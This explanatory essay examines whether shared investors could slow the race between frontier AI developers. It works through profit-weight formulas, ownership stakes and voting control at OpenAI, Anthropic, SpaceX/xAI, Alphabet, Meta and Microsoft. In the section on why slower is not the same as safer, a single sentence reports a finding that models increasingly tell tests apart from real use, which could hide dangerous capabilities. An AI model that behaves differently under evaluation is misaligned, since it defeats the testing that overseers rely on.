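# Can Common Ownership Slow the AI Race When Labs Are Privately Held or Chinese?

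## What is common ownership, and what would it need to slow an AI race?

Common ownership means that the same investor holds shares in two or more competing firms. Anyone who buys an index fund that holds shares in every large listed company becomes a part-owner of rival airlines, banks and software companies. Since the early 1980s, a line of economic theory has held that such investors would earn more if their companies competed less, and that managers might compete less to serve them. Antitrust lawyers treat this as a danger because weaker competition usually means higher prices. Some people who worry about the speed of AI development think common ownership might be useful, because shareholders who own stakes in several leading AI companies might prefer a slower race.

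Whether common owners could slow the race depends on who owns the companies. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have traded on the stock market for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI was still private. Much of the competition is Chinese.

### Three kinds of stake

A fund that holds shares in both Alphabet and Meta is a common owner of two frontier developers, or labs, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The fund earns more when the two companies' combined earnings rise.

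Cross-ownership means that one firm holds shares in a competitor. For example, Google holds a stake in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. *Common Ownership*, a guide for antitrust practitioners by the economists Ederer and Tecu (2025), points out that the US government's 2023 Merger Guidelines also distinguish cross-ownership from common ownership. Google's managers see the Anthropic stake in their own accounts, so nobody has to persuade them to care about it. A common owner, by contrast, has to influence the managers of both firms from outside.

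A strategic investor is a company that invests in a lab and also has a business interest in it, usually as its supplier of chips or cloud computing. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon sells more when Anthropic trains more, so it has a reason to want Anthropic to spend freely. Google also sells computing power to Anthropic, which makes it both a strategic investor and a cross-owner.

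### Why a shared owner dislikes an expensive fight

Suppose labs A and B sell similar models to the same businesses. A could spend an extra $100 million on a faster release and win customers from B worth $120 million in profit. A shareholder who owns 10% of A and nothing else would gain $2 million, a tenth of the $20 million left after the spending. A shareholder who owns 10% of each lab would gain the same $2 million through A but lose $12 million through B, for a net loss of $10 million, because the spending only moved profit from one of their labs to the other.

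Most research on common ownership concerns prices, but the theory also applies to investment. *The Common Ownership Hypothesis* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2019) lists reduced investment, less innovation and entry into fewer new markets among the ways common ownership might soften competition. In theory, this can happen without collusion, because each firm has a reason to do a little less to hurt a rival that its own shareholders partly own.

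The example assumes that A's spending takes customers from B. If the new model instead attracts businesses that had bought no AI before, B loses nothing and both shareholders approve. And if A's research leaks, a shared owner may want more of it. Say A could spend $100 million on research that would earn A $90 million and, through published ideas and staff who change jobs, save B $40 million. A would refuse if it considered only its own profit. An owner of 10% of each lab would lose $1 million on A, gain $4 million on B, and tell A to go ahead. Ederer and Tecu describe evidence that common ownership is associated with less innovation between firms that sell close substitutes, and with more innovation between firms that work on similar technology. AI labs seem to fit both descriptions, so the theory alone doesn't show whether shared owners would want less research or more.

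### The profit weight

Economists measure this with the profit weight, which is how much a firm values a dollar of its rival's profit, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as its own). A's raid earns A $20 million and costs B $120 million. If A's managers act on a profit weight, the raid is worth doing only if the weight is below one-sixth, or about 0.17, because A's gain is one-sixth of B's loss.

To see where the weight comes from, assume that managers try to maximise what their shareholders earn across everything those shareholders own. Shareholders own different things, so managers have to decide whose interests count for how much. A shareholder's control weight is that measure of influence, and it can differ from the share of the firm the person owns. Now multiply each shareholder's combined profit from A and B by that shareholder's control weight in A, add up the results, and rescale so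 that a dollar of A's own profit counts as exactly one. The number left standing in front of B's profit is A's profit weight on B:

profit weight of A on B = Σ (control weight in A × stake in B) ÷ Σ (control weight in A × stake in A)

Both sums run over all of A's shareholders. The formula goes back to *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000), which separates financial interest from corporate control.

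Suppose A has two shareholders, a founder who owns 80% of A and nothing in B, and a fund that owns 20% of each. If control follows ownership, the numerator is 0.8 × 0 plus 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the denominator is 0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The weight is about 0.06, so A goes ahead with the raid. The table keeps the fund's holdings the same and changes only who else owns A and who decides.

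| Who owns the other 80% of A | Fund's control weight in A | A's profit weight on B | Does the raid pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder with all the votes | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A founder with votes in proportion to shares | 0.2 | 0.06 | Yes |
| A founder who shares control equally with the fund | 0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| 800,000 small savers with votes in proportion to shares | 0.2 | almost 1 | No |

In the last row, each saver owns a millionth of A and has a millionth of the control. The product of those two numbers is so small that all 800,000 savers together add almost nothing to the sum. The fund still owns 20%, but it now accounts for nearly all of the sum. Dispersed ownership therefore raises the calculated weight, while a dominant founder lowers it.

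Ederer and Tecu report a study of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, in which the average profit weight between pairs of firms rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. The researchers calculated these weights from ownership records, assuming that the theory is right and that control takes a particular form. They did not observe managers applying the weights, and most of the pairs were not competitors. Estimates based on actual prices have been lower. Breakfast-cereal prices fit a model in which firms maximise their own profits better than one in which they maximise their owners' profits, though a smaller positive weight remains possible. One price-based estimate for airlines found effects well below those the full theory predicts.

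The weakest part of any such calculation is its measure of control. Most studies assume one share, one vote because they have no better measure. Ederer and Tecu point out that whether a shareholder with 49% of a company controls it depends on whether somebody else has the other 51%. With private companies, outsiders often cannot see who owns what, which is also a problem for the later sections that try to put weights on real labs.

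### Does it happen among listed firms?

Economists disagree about whether common ownership weakens competition, even where shareholder records are good. The best-known evidence is from American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that ticket prices moved with common ownership on a given route, even when they used only the change in ownership that followed the combination of two large asset managers. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, objected that the correlation comes from the airlines' market shares, which form part of the ownership measure. As they explain in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022), the correlation survived when they combined placebo ownership figures with real market shares, but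 disappeared when they combined real ownership with placebo market shares. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the placebo itself moves with market shares, so the test cannot separate the two. Reviews of the literature are also divided, partly because the same people write them. Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone (2023), in *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature*, found relatively little evidence of lower competition in the newest and most careful papers, whereas Schmalz had earlier read the literature as confirming the effect. The most recent review, by Ederer and Tecu (September 2025), finds evidence of softer competition in several industries but calls the results contested. Abraham, Ederer and Marvao (2026), in *Common Ownership and Collusion*, studied Sweden's legal cartels and found that firms with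 higher profit weights were more likely to join one, though mostly in pairs where the rival stayed out. For AI, the safest assumption seems to be that common ownership has some effect, but one that is weaker than the formula implies and varies by industry.

### What "race" means, and why slower is not the same as safer

An AI race here means how much labs spend to get or stay ahead and how quickly they release what they build. The worry is that both leave less time for safety work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked with OpenAI, explains how this can happen. Careful development involves testing a system, studying its likely effects, and sometimes delaying or abandoning it. This takes money and time, and delay hurts a lab most when being first brings an advantage, such as customers who find it a nuisance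 to switch, or early access to scarce chips and researchers.

Companies can face pressure to trade safety for speed even in a race with no finish line. Askell and colleagues consider a perpetual contest in which each company tries to stay ahead. The pressure is then greatest when the gap between companies is small. They also acknowledge that first movers do not always win. In many industries the second company to arrive does better after watching the first one's mistakes, and if AI turns out like that, the pressure to rush is weaker.

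Time for testing has probably become more valuable since they wrote. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If labs competed less intensely, by spending less on winning or releasing models more slowly, they might have more time to deal with this problem.

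Common ownership might also fail to improve safety. A shared owner wants less rivalry because rivalry is expensive, and a lab that cuts its budget can cut its safety team along with everything else. The profit weight also makes A take B's profits into account, but harm to the public mostly appears in neither company's profits. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing that kind of harm because much of it falls on other people. This problem remains even with a profit weight of 1, when A and B behave like a single merged firm. Competition can even help with safety when customers are able to tell which product is safer and choose accordingly, and softer competition would weaken that incentive.

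The theory does fit well when an accident at one lab would hurt the others. If an accident at A led to heavy regulation of every lab, or scared off everyone's customers, B's profits would fall, and an investor in both would want A to be careful. Askell and colleagues list large shared losses among the conditions that make cooperation between companies easier. It is hard to say how much of AI risk works this way, but a scandal would fit better than a slow, diffuse harm that nobody traces back to a company.

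### Four conditions

For common ownership to slow an AI race, four things have to be true together.

1. The same investors must hold sizeable stakes in the rivals. In the two-shareholder case with proportional votes, cutting the fund's share of B from 20% to 1% takes the profit weight from 0.06 to 0.003, which would change no manager's mind. Many holdings in AI labs are smaller than they look because they are indirect. A fund that owns 7% of a parent company which in turn owns 10% of a lab has a look-through stake of 0.7%, found by multiplying the two, and it is the parent that holds any votes in the lab.

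2. Those investors must influence the people who set the pace. Gerardi and colleagues point out that the founding models simply assume this: the manager knows what every shareholder wants and acts on it. Real managers have their own aims and limited knowledge of their shareholders' portfolios, which is why companies go to such trouble over pay contracts and boards. If the shared owners' control weight is zero, the size of their stakes is irrelevant, as the first row of the table shows.

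3. They must gain from a slower race, once all their other holdings count as well. Gerardi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the fund manager Vanguard, which in early 2022 held $30.1 billion of Exxon and $27.3 billion of Chevron but also shares in Delta, Southwest and United. Dearer fuel would help the first group and hurt the second. An investor in AI labs may likewise own the chipmakers that supply them and thousands of companies that hope to buy cheap AI, and could lose more on those than it saved on the labs.

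4. Their holdings must cover enough of the field. The profit weight runs between pairs of firms, and a competitor in which the shared owners hold nothing gets no weight at all, nor has it any reason to hold back in return. A lawsuit over coal, which Ederer and Tecu summarise, gives an idea of what partial coverage can look like. Texas and other states allege that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street used their shareholdings to get listed coal companies to cut output. In one Wyoming basin the three listed producers dug about 63% of the coal in 2022 and four private companies dug the rest. According to the complaint, the listed companies cut production, the private ones did not, and prices rose anyway. The court has let the case proceed but has not ruled on whether any of this is true. Even if it is, a coal company that holds back loses some sales for a while, whereas a lab that holds back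 may find that an outside developer has overtaken it.

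## Who owns the Western frontier developers, and how much do the owners overlap?

Of the six Western developers compared here, only OpenAI is still private. Microsoft is included because it trains its own models, in addition to owning part of OpenAI.

The table shows the largest economic stakes in each company, meaning shares of its profits and value, with or without votes. It gives a range where the companies' own figures leave the exact stake uncertain.

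| Company | On the stock market? | Largest economic stakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Microsoft 23–27%, OpenAI Foundation 22–26%, SoftBank at least 8%, Amazon about 6%, Nvidia about 4% |
| Anthropic | Since 19 November 2026 | Amazon 14.7% (23.8% if all its notes became shares), Google 13.7% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Since 12 June 2026 | Elon Musk 40–46%, Valor Equity Partners about 4%, Google 6.1% at the end of 2025 and probably less now |
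| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Mostly funds and other outside investors, with a minority held by the founders |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg 13%, the rest mostly funds and other outside investors |
| Microsoft | Yes | Almost entirely funds and other outside investors |

### How firm the figures are

OpenAI does not publish a list of its shareholders. After its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit from which the company grew, held about 26%. Both figures predate a very large sale of new shares. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, which raised its valuation from $730 billion to $840 billion. If Microsoft and the Foundation bought no new shares, the sale would reduce their stakes to about 23% each. OpenAI valued the Foundation's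 stake at "over $180 billion" after the deal, which is a little over 21% of $840 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth about $218 billion, so the Foundation's share has probably fallen to the low twenties.

The same calculation gives Amazon 6.0% and Nvidia 3.6%, assuming they pay in full. SoftBank already owned shares, and according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), its total investment was due to reach about $65 billion by October. That is 7.7% of $840 billion, but SoftBank's real share must be larger because it bought its earlier shares at lower prices. A leaked table gives more exact percentages for OpenAI's smaller holders, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and the figures above do not rely on it.

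Anthropic had to disclose much more to investors when it listed. Asianet Newsable took the 14.7% and 13.7% figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus. Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Exchanging them all would give Amazon 23.8% of Anthropic, but Amazon has kept a cap on its ownership, so the notes remain loans for now. None of these shares carries a vote.

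The two percentages are projections that assume a price of $74 a share and a $26 billion private sale to technology companies alongside the public offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic then charged $83 a share and sold about 150 million more shares than planned, and its banks exercised an option to buy a similar number on top of that. If all the extra shares were newly issued, Amazon's stake would be about 14.4% and Google's about 13.3%. The calculations below use the published figures because the difference is too small to matter here.

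The size of Musk's stake in SpaceX depends on which shares are counted. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists him with 6.07 billion of the 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, or 46%, excluding his unexercised options. About 1.3 billion of those shares vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and, for most of them, also founds a Mars colony of a million people. Without them his stake is 40%. Before the listing, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported a stake of about 42%. Valor, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, holds a little under 4%.

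Google's share of SpaceX is the least certain number in the table. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) gives 6.11% at the end of 2025, from a disclosure that SpaceX made in Alaska. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI and sold new shares, both of which would normally shrink an existing stake. Its June prospectus lists only Musk as holding more than 5% of any voting class. Five per cent of the ordinary Class A shares was then only about 2.8% of the company, so either Google had sold many of its shares or SpaceX counted shares differently in the two filings. Until Google or SpaceX publishes a newer number, 6% is best read as an upper limit.

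Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside Garfinkle and Oreskovic's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up* (2026). No outside company holds a comparably important stake in Alphabet or Microsoft. The big index-fund managers are typically among the largest outside shareholders in such companies.

### Companies that own part of a rival, or part of two

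Two of the six developers own large stakes in competitors. Google owns about a seventh of Anthropic and a smaller stake in the owner of xAI. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and a smaller stake in Anthropic. The Tech Portal lists Microsoft among the buyers in Anthropic's private share sale, along with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC. In its prospectus, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

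Amazon and Nvidia own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon is the clearest case of a single investor with a substantial share of each, holding 14.7% of Anthropic and 6% of OpenAI. Take the raid described earlier, in which one lab spends $100 million to win $120 million of profit from another. If Anthropic did this to OpenAI, Amazon would gain 14.7% of Anthropic's $20 million net gain, or $2.9 million, and lose 6% of OpenAI's $120 million loss, or $7.2 million. If OpenAI did it to Anthropic, Amazon would gain $1.2 million and lose $17.6 million. Leaving aside what it earns as a supplier, Amazon would lose overall in both cases, but about four times as much in the second.

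By the same arithmetic, Amazon would favor Anthropic over OpenAI. It would welcome an Anthropic raid on OpenAI once Anthropic's net gain exceeded about 41% of OpenAI's loss, but it would object to an OpenAI raid on Anthropic until OpenAI's gain reached about two and a half times Anthropic's loss. An investor with unequal stakes wants less fighting overall, but it also wants the lab it owns more of to win.

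### Ninety-odd shared investors

News outlets usually describe the overlap between OpenAI and Anthropic by counting shared investors. In June 2026, WIRED found roughly 90 firms that had backed both, using records from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. NDTV reported that these firms made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's. At least 13 of the 31 investors that Anthropic named in its latest funding round also had a stake in OpenAI. Many of the shared investors had also backed xAI.

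*Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a September New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a later count from the same database of at least 95 shared investors. It puts OpenAI's total at roughly 230 investors and Anthropic's at roughly 300, so the shared investors were still about 41% of OpenAI's and 32% of Anthropic's. The rise from 90 to 95 probably means little, because private investment records are patchy and the Times count includes people who bought shares second-hand from employees or early backers.

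The Times article also says that Google took a stake in both labs. OpenAI did not name Google among its investors in February, and the claim seems to have no other support, so the figures here exclude any Google stake in OpenAI.

A simple count of investors gives a wealth manager with a few million dollars of second-hand shares the same weight as Amazon. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) collects reported sizes for some of the holders below 5%, whom Anthropic did not have to name. Sequoia Capital, which backs both labs, had put about $3 billion into Anthropic. Altimeter Capital, another shared investor, put in $2 billion in May 2026, which bought about 0.2% of the company at that funding round's valuation of $965 billion. ICONIQ Capital had one of the largest financial stakes, at a reported $17 billion. That is about 1.5% of the company at the listing price, or somewhat more if the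 report valued the stake at an earlier, lower price.

Venture firms owned larger shares of older start-ups. According to the Times article, Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it listed and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber, and each firm had a partner on the board. Facebook had raised $2.4 billion by the time it listed, whereas Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion, so a venture firm's investment buys a much smaller share of either lab. Most of the 95 investors counted therefore hold very little of either lab, and those with large stakes are mainly the labs' suppliers.

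Some important backers have also invested in only one of the two labs. According to NDTV, Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital had invested only in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst only in Anthropic. Such a shareholder gains when its lab wins at the other's expense.

Large asset managers were buying Anthropic shares before the company's listing. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists Capital Group, Fidelity, Baillie Gifford and Blackstone among the participants in one of Anthropic's private rounds. Firms of this kind hold shares across the stock market, so they were common owners of Anthropic and its listed rivals while Anthropic was still private. Counting only the investors that Anthropic shares with OpenAI misses this overlap.

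### What a stock-market listing changes

Private companies choose their shareholders, at least initially. Once a company lists, anyone can buy its shares, and index funds buy them more or less automatically, in proportion to their index weights.

A newly listed company can now qualify for the Nasdaq-100, an index of the hundred largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, after only 15 trading days under the index's Fast Entry rule (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot*, 2026). SpaceX listed on 12 June (Financial Express, *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027*, 2026) and was in the index by July. Anthropic has not joined yet, but Nasdaq announced in early December that it would enter on 21 December 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution*, 2026; Reuters in The Standard, *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100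 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*, 2026). Anthropic is also due to enter the Russell 1000, a broader index of large American companies, on 14 December.

Anyone who buys a Nasdaq-100 fund owns shares in most of the Western frontier developers. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) lists index weights of 9.19% for Alphabet, 8.95% for Microsoft, 4.86% for SpaceX and 4.14% for Meta, so about 27% of the fund is invested in companies that train frontier models. Adding Amazon and Nvidia raises the share to about 44%, before Anthropic joins the index. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most professional investors would also buy a spread of the big AI companies rather than try to pick a winner.

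Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 own only a small share of each company in it. NDTV Profit puts the money tracking the index at over $800 billion. Alphabet's weight is 9.19%, so about $74 billion of that is in Alphabet, which was worth $3.49 trillion in mid-November. Funds from many managers therefore own about 2% of Alphabet between them. An analyst at JPMorgan expected Anthropic's entry to the index to bring more than $12 billion of buying, which is around 1% of the company at its listing price and less at the higher price it had reached by December. The largest fund families own more than this because they also run actively managed funds and funds that track other indices.

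Fund families cannot own much of Anthropic or SpaceX yet, because few of the shares are for sale. Anthropic and its banks sold about 1.1 billion shares to the public, between 8 and 9% of the company. SpaceX sold about 5%. Even a fund family that bought every share in the SpaceX offering would hold at most an eighth of Musk's stake.

More Anthropic shares will reach the market as restrictions on sales by existing holders end. The Tech Portal reports that most of these holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, while the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% agreed to wait up to 365. About 3.6 billion shares, roughly a quarter of those outstanding, can be sold sooner. Common ownership rises when a venture firm that backed only Anthropic sells to a fund family that also owns Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Over a year or two, such sales could change who owns Anthropic more than the listing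 did. That depends on who wants to sell, and Amazon and Google have given no sign that they do.

OpenAI is still private. It had aimed to list in late 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion, The Decoder reported in June. By December it planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets when too few investors came forward. Its new shareholders therefore still come from the same pool of private investors as before. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) attributes the overlap between the two companies' investors to the size of their simultaneous fundraisings, which had to draw on the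 same investors.

### Looking through the parent companies

A fund that owns no OpenAI shares can still own part of it through Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Suppose a large fund family holds 8% of each of those three and of Alphabet, a plausible stake for one of the largest managers. Each entry in the table is 8% of the parent's stake in the lab, so the results rise or fall in proportion to the assumed 8%.

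| Held through | Indirect share of OpenAI | Indirect share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.9–2.2% | Small, size unpublished |
| Amazon | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Nvidia | 0.3% | Small, size unpublished |
| Alphabet | None | 1.1% |
| Total | 2.6–2.9% | 2.3% |

Microsoft and Nvidia each own less than 5% of Anthropic, because Anthropic would otherwise have had to name them. Together they would add at most 0.8 percentage points to the second column. If Amazon converted all its notes into shares, the total for Anthropic would be about 2.9%. The fund family might also own shares in SoftBank, which trades in Tokyo, and an 8% stake would add at least 0.6% of OpenAI.

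If the fund family bought 8% of the Anthropic shares sold to the public, it would directly gain only about 0.7% of the company. For now, a typical index investor's stake in Anthropic comes mostly through Amazon and Alphabet.

These stakes are also small compared with the rest of what the fund owns. Asianet Newsable calculated that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about 5% of Amazon's market value, and Google's about 4% of Alphabet's. An investor with $100 in Amazon has about $5 in Anthropic and $95 in Amazon's other businesses.

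The fund family's look-through stakes give it more reason to object to some competition than to others. If a dollar of profit moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, it loses between 2.6 and 2.9 cents and gains 2.3 cents, so it has little stake in who wins and would object mainly to the cost of the contest. If the dollar moves from Google's Gemini business to Anthropic, Alphabet gets back 13.7 cents through its stake and Amazon gains 14.7 cents, but the other 72 cents go to Anthropic's other shareholders. The fund family loses nearly 6 cents overall. Its interest in softer competition is strongest where it owns the rivals directly, which means among Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

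### Are the stakes large enough?

The first condition was that the same investors hold sizeable stakes in the rivals. One way to test it is to put these holdings into the profit-weight formula and assume that every share carries one vote. That assumption is false at several of the companies, but it separates who owns the labs from who runs them.

Amazon is the only large holder with known stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The numerator of OpenAI's weight on Anthropic is therefore Amazon's 6% of OpenAI times its 14.7% of Anthropic, or 0.0088. The denominator is the sum of the squares of OpenAI's main stakes (23.5% for Microsoft, 22.6% for the Foundation, then SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia), or 0.117, which gives a weight of about 0.08. Anthropic's weight on OpenAI has the same numerator, but Anthropic's only large holders are Amazon and Google, whose squared stakes add up to 0.040, so the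 weight is about 0.22. If Microsoft held 1% of Anthropic, the first weight would rise by about 0.02 and the second by about 0.06. The raid described earlier is worthwhile only below a weight of 0.17, so by this measure Anthropic would pass it up and OpenAI would go ahead.

For the listed companies, I assume that three fund families each hold 8% of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and that every other shareholder except Zuckerberg has a small stake.

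| Whose decision | Which rival | Profit weight if every share had a vote | Owners who pull it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Meta | Close to 1 | None of any size |
| Meta | Alphabet | About 0.5 | Zuckerberg |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | About 0.2 | Google |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | About 0.08 | Microsoft, the Foundation, SoftBank |
| SpaceX | Meta | About 0.01, if the three families have 1% each | Musk |

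The condition holds by a wide margin among the companies that have been publicly traded longest, and fails at SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic fall in between, with most of the overlap coming through Amazon. Even if the three fund families each held 8% of SpaceX, its weight would be only about 0.08, because Musk's stake is so much larger than everyone else's.

Around the time Anthropic first filed for its listing, Senator Bernie Sanders suggested an American sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, Axios reported. Such a fund would be a far larger common owner than any asset manager. Without one, a stock-market listing would raise OpenAI's weight in index funds' portfolios only slowly, because the funds would receive its new shares a few per cent at a time while Microsoft and the Foundation kept theirs.

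## Can the shared owners influence how fast the labs move?

The profit weights so far are calculated as if every share carried one vote. Of the six companies, only Microsoft gives each share one vote. At the other five, founders, a foundation or a trust hold most of the power.

How fast a lab moves depends on a few decisions, such as how much computing power to buy, when to start a large training run and when to release the resulting model. The chief executive makes most of them, and the board can overrule or replace the chief executive. An owner who wants to slow the lab down therefore has to influence who sits on the board, or find another way to pressure the managers.

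### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share. People who buy on the stock market get Class A shares, with one vote each. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share through Founder LLC. That share has no claim on Anthropic's profits, but it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of them can control its votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. According to Financial Express, each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, which brings the seven founders' combined total to about 61%.

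The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent people with no financial interest in the company and with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they exercise their power by choosing directors. A general shareholder vote fills the remaining seats, but the founders hold a majority in that vote, so the outside shareholders could not elect a single director even if they all voted the same way.

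Amazon, the largest known shared owner of Anthropic and OpenAI, has no general votes at Anthropic, and neither does Google. Both hold Class N shares, which Anthropic created mainly for strategic partners. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon owns 33.9% of this class and Google 31.6%. Those holdings make up 14.7% and 13.7% of the whole company, so about 43% of Anthropic's stock must be Class N and carry no general votes.

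Amazon would not gain votes by waiving its 12% ownership cap, because its notes convert into nonvoting Class N shares. (Amazon may count shares differently for the cap, since its published stake is already above 12%.) However, Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold to a large fund family, the votes would go to an investor that probably also owns Alphabet and Microsoft, but those votes would still be part of the 49.9% that cannot outvote the founders.

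According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone. Shareholders could then compete for the seats that the trust does not fill, but only for some of them in any one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely and the trust to take over after enough of them leave. On his reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Outside investors do not have a decisive role before or after the founders leave.

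### The profit weight with real votes

We first assume that control follows ownership. The earlier calculation for Anthropic left out the founders because each owns less than 2% of the company. But they vote as a bloc, and their 1.7 billion shares (including options) come to just under 13% of Anthropic, so it makes more sense to count them as one shareholder.

- Numerator: Amazon's 14.7% of Anthropic times its 6% of OpenAI, or 0.147 × 0.06 = 0.0088.
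- Denominator: the squared stakes of Amazon, Google and the founders, or 0.0216 + 0.0188 + 0.0165 = 0.0569.
- Weight: 0.0088 ÷ 0.0569, or about 0.16.

This weight is lower than the earlier estimate of 0.22 and just under 0.17, the threshold at which the $100 million raid stops being worthwhile. Anthropic would therefore go ahead with the raid, which the earlier estimate ruled out. The weight is so close to the threshold that the decision can depend on how one counts seven people.

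If the calculation uses votes instead of ownership, Amazon and Google drop out. The founders have 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares, which gives 0.61 × 0.13, or 0.079, in the denominator. The voters who also own part of OpenAI are mostly fund families. If three families each bought 8% of the shares that Anthropic sold to the public, each would have about 0.6% of the votes and, by the earlier estimate, indirectly own about 2.7% of OpenAI. Their combined numerator would be 3 × 0.006 × 0.027, or about 0.0005, and the weight would be about 0.006.

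That could rise as more shares reach the market. If the three families each ended up with 8% of all Class A shares, each would have about 4% of the votes and the weight would be roughly 0.04. Even this estimate is generous because it treats a minority of the votes as a share of control, and the weight is zero if the founders' majority settles every vote.

### Trustees who own nothing

The formula gives the trust no weight, even though the trust picks most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake, so their terms in the numerator and denominator are zero, however much control they have.

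The result can be absurd. Suppose a trust had 99% of the control over a lab, and the other 1% belonged to a fund that owned 5% of the lab and 5% of its rival. The trust drops out of the calculation, the fund's terms are the same in the numerator and denominator, and the profit weight is 1, as though the fund ran the lab. If the trust had all the control, the calculation would be zero divided by zero.

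The formula predicts how people trade one company's profits against another's, but Anthropic wants trustees who care about neither. Their decisions will depend on what they think the company's mission requires. They might favour a delay because a model looks dangerous, or want Anthropic to hurry because they think a careful lab should stay in front. Anthropic warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. If the trust did order a slowdown, common ownership would not be the cause.

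### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation kept formal control of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring through its right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Fortune (2026) writes that the restructuring gave up almost three-quarters of the non-profit's control to private investors and employees, but this is a fair description only of who will receive the profits.

The formula can handle this case, because the Foundation has a financial stake in OpenAI but no known stake in Anthropic. If the Foundation has all the control, OpenAI's profit weight on Anthropic falls from about 0.08 to zero, and Amazon's and Microsoft's shares in both companies no longer matter.

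The Foundation is a charity, though, and its directors are supposed to put its mission ahead of the value of its shares. Most of them also sit on the company's board, as all but one did when the restructuring took effect. So in practice OpenAI's directors mostly choose themselves, and outsiders can influence them only by persuasion.

### SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft

Elon Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it listed, according to investingLive (2026), mainly because he owned 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He had about 82.4% after the offering, according to Fortune (2026). The latest figure, from an August notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is still more than 82%, as trend's *Pflichtmitteilung* reports. The notice lists his economic stake as 48.4%, slightly above the range given earlier, probably because it counts some options.

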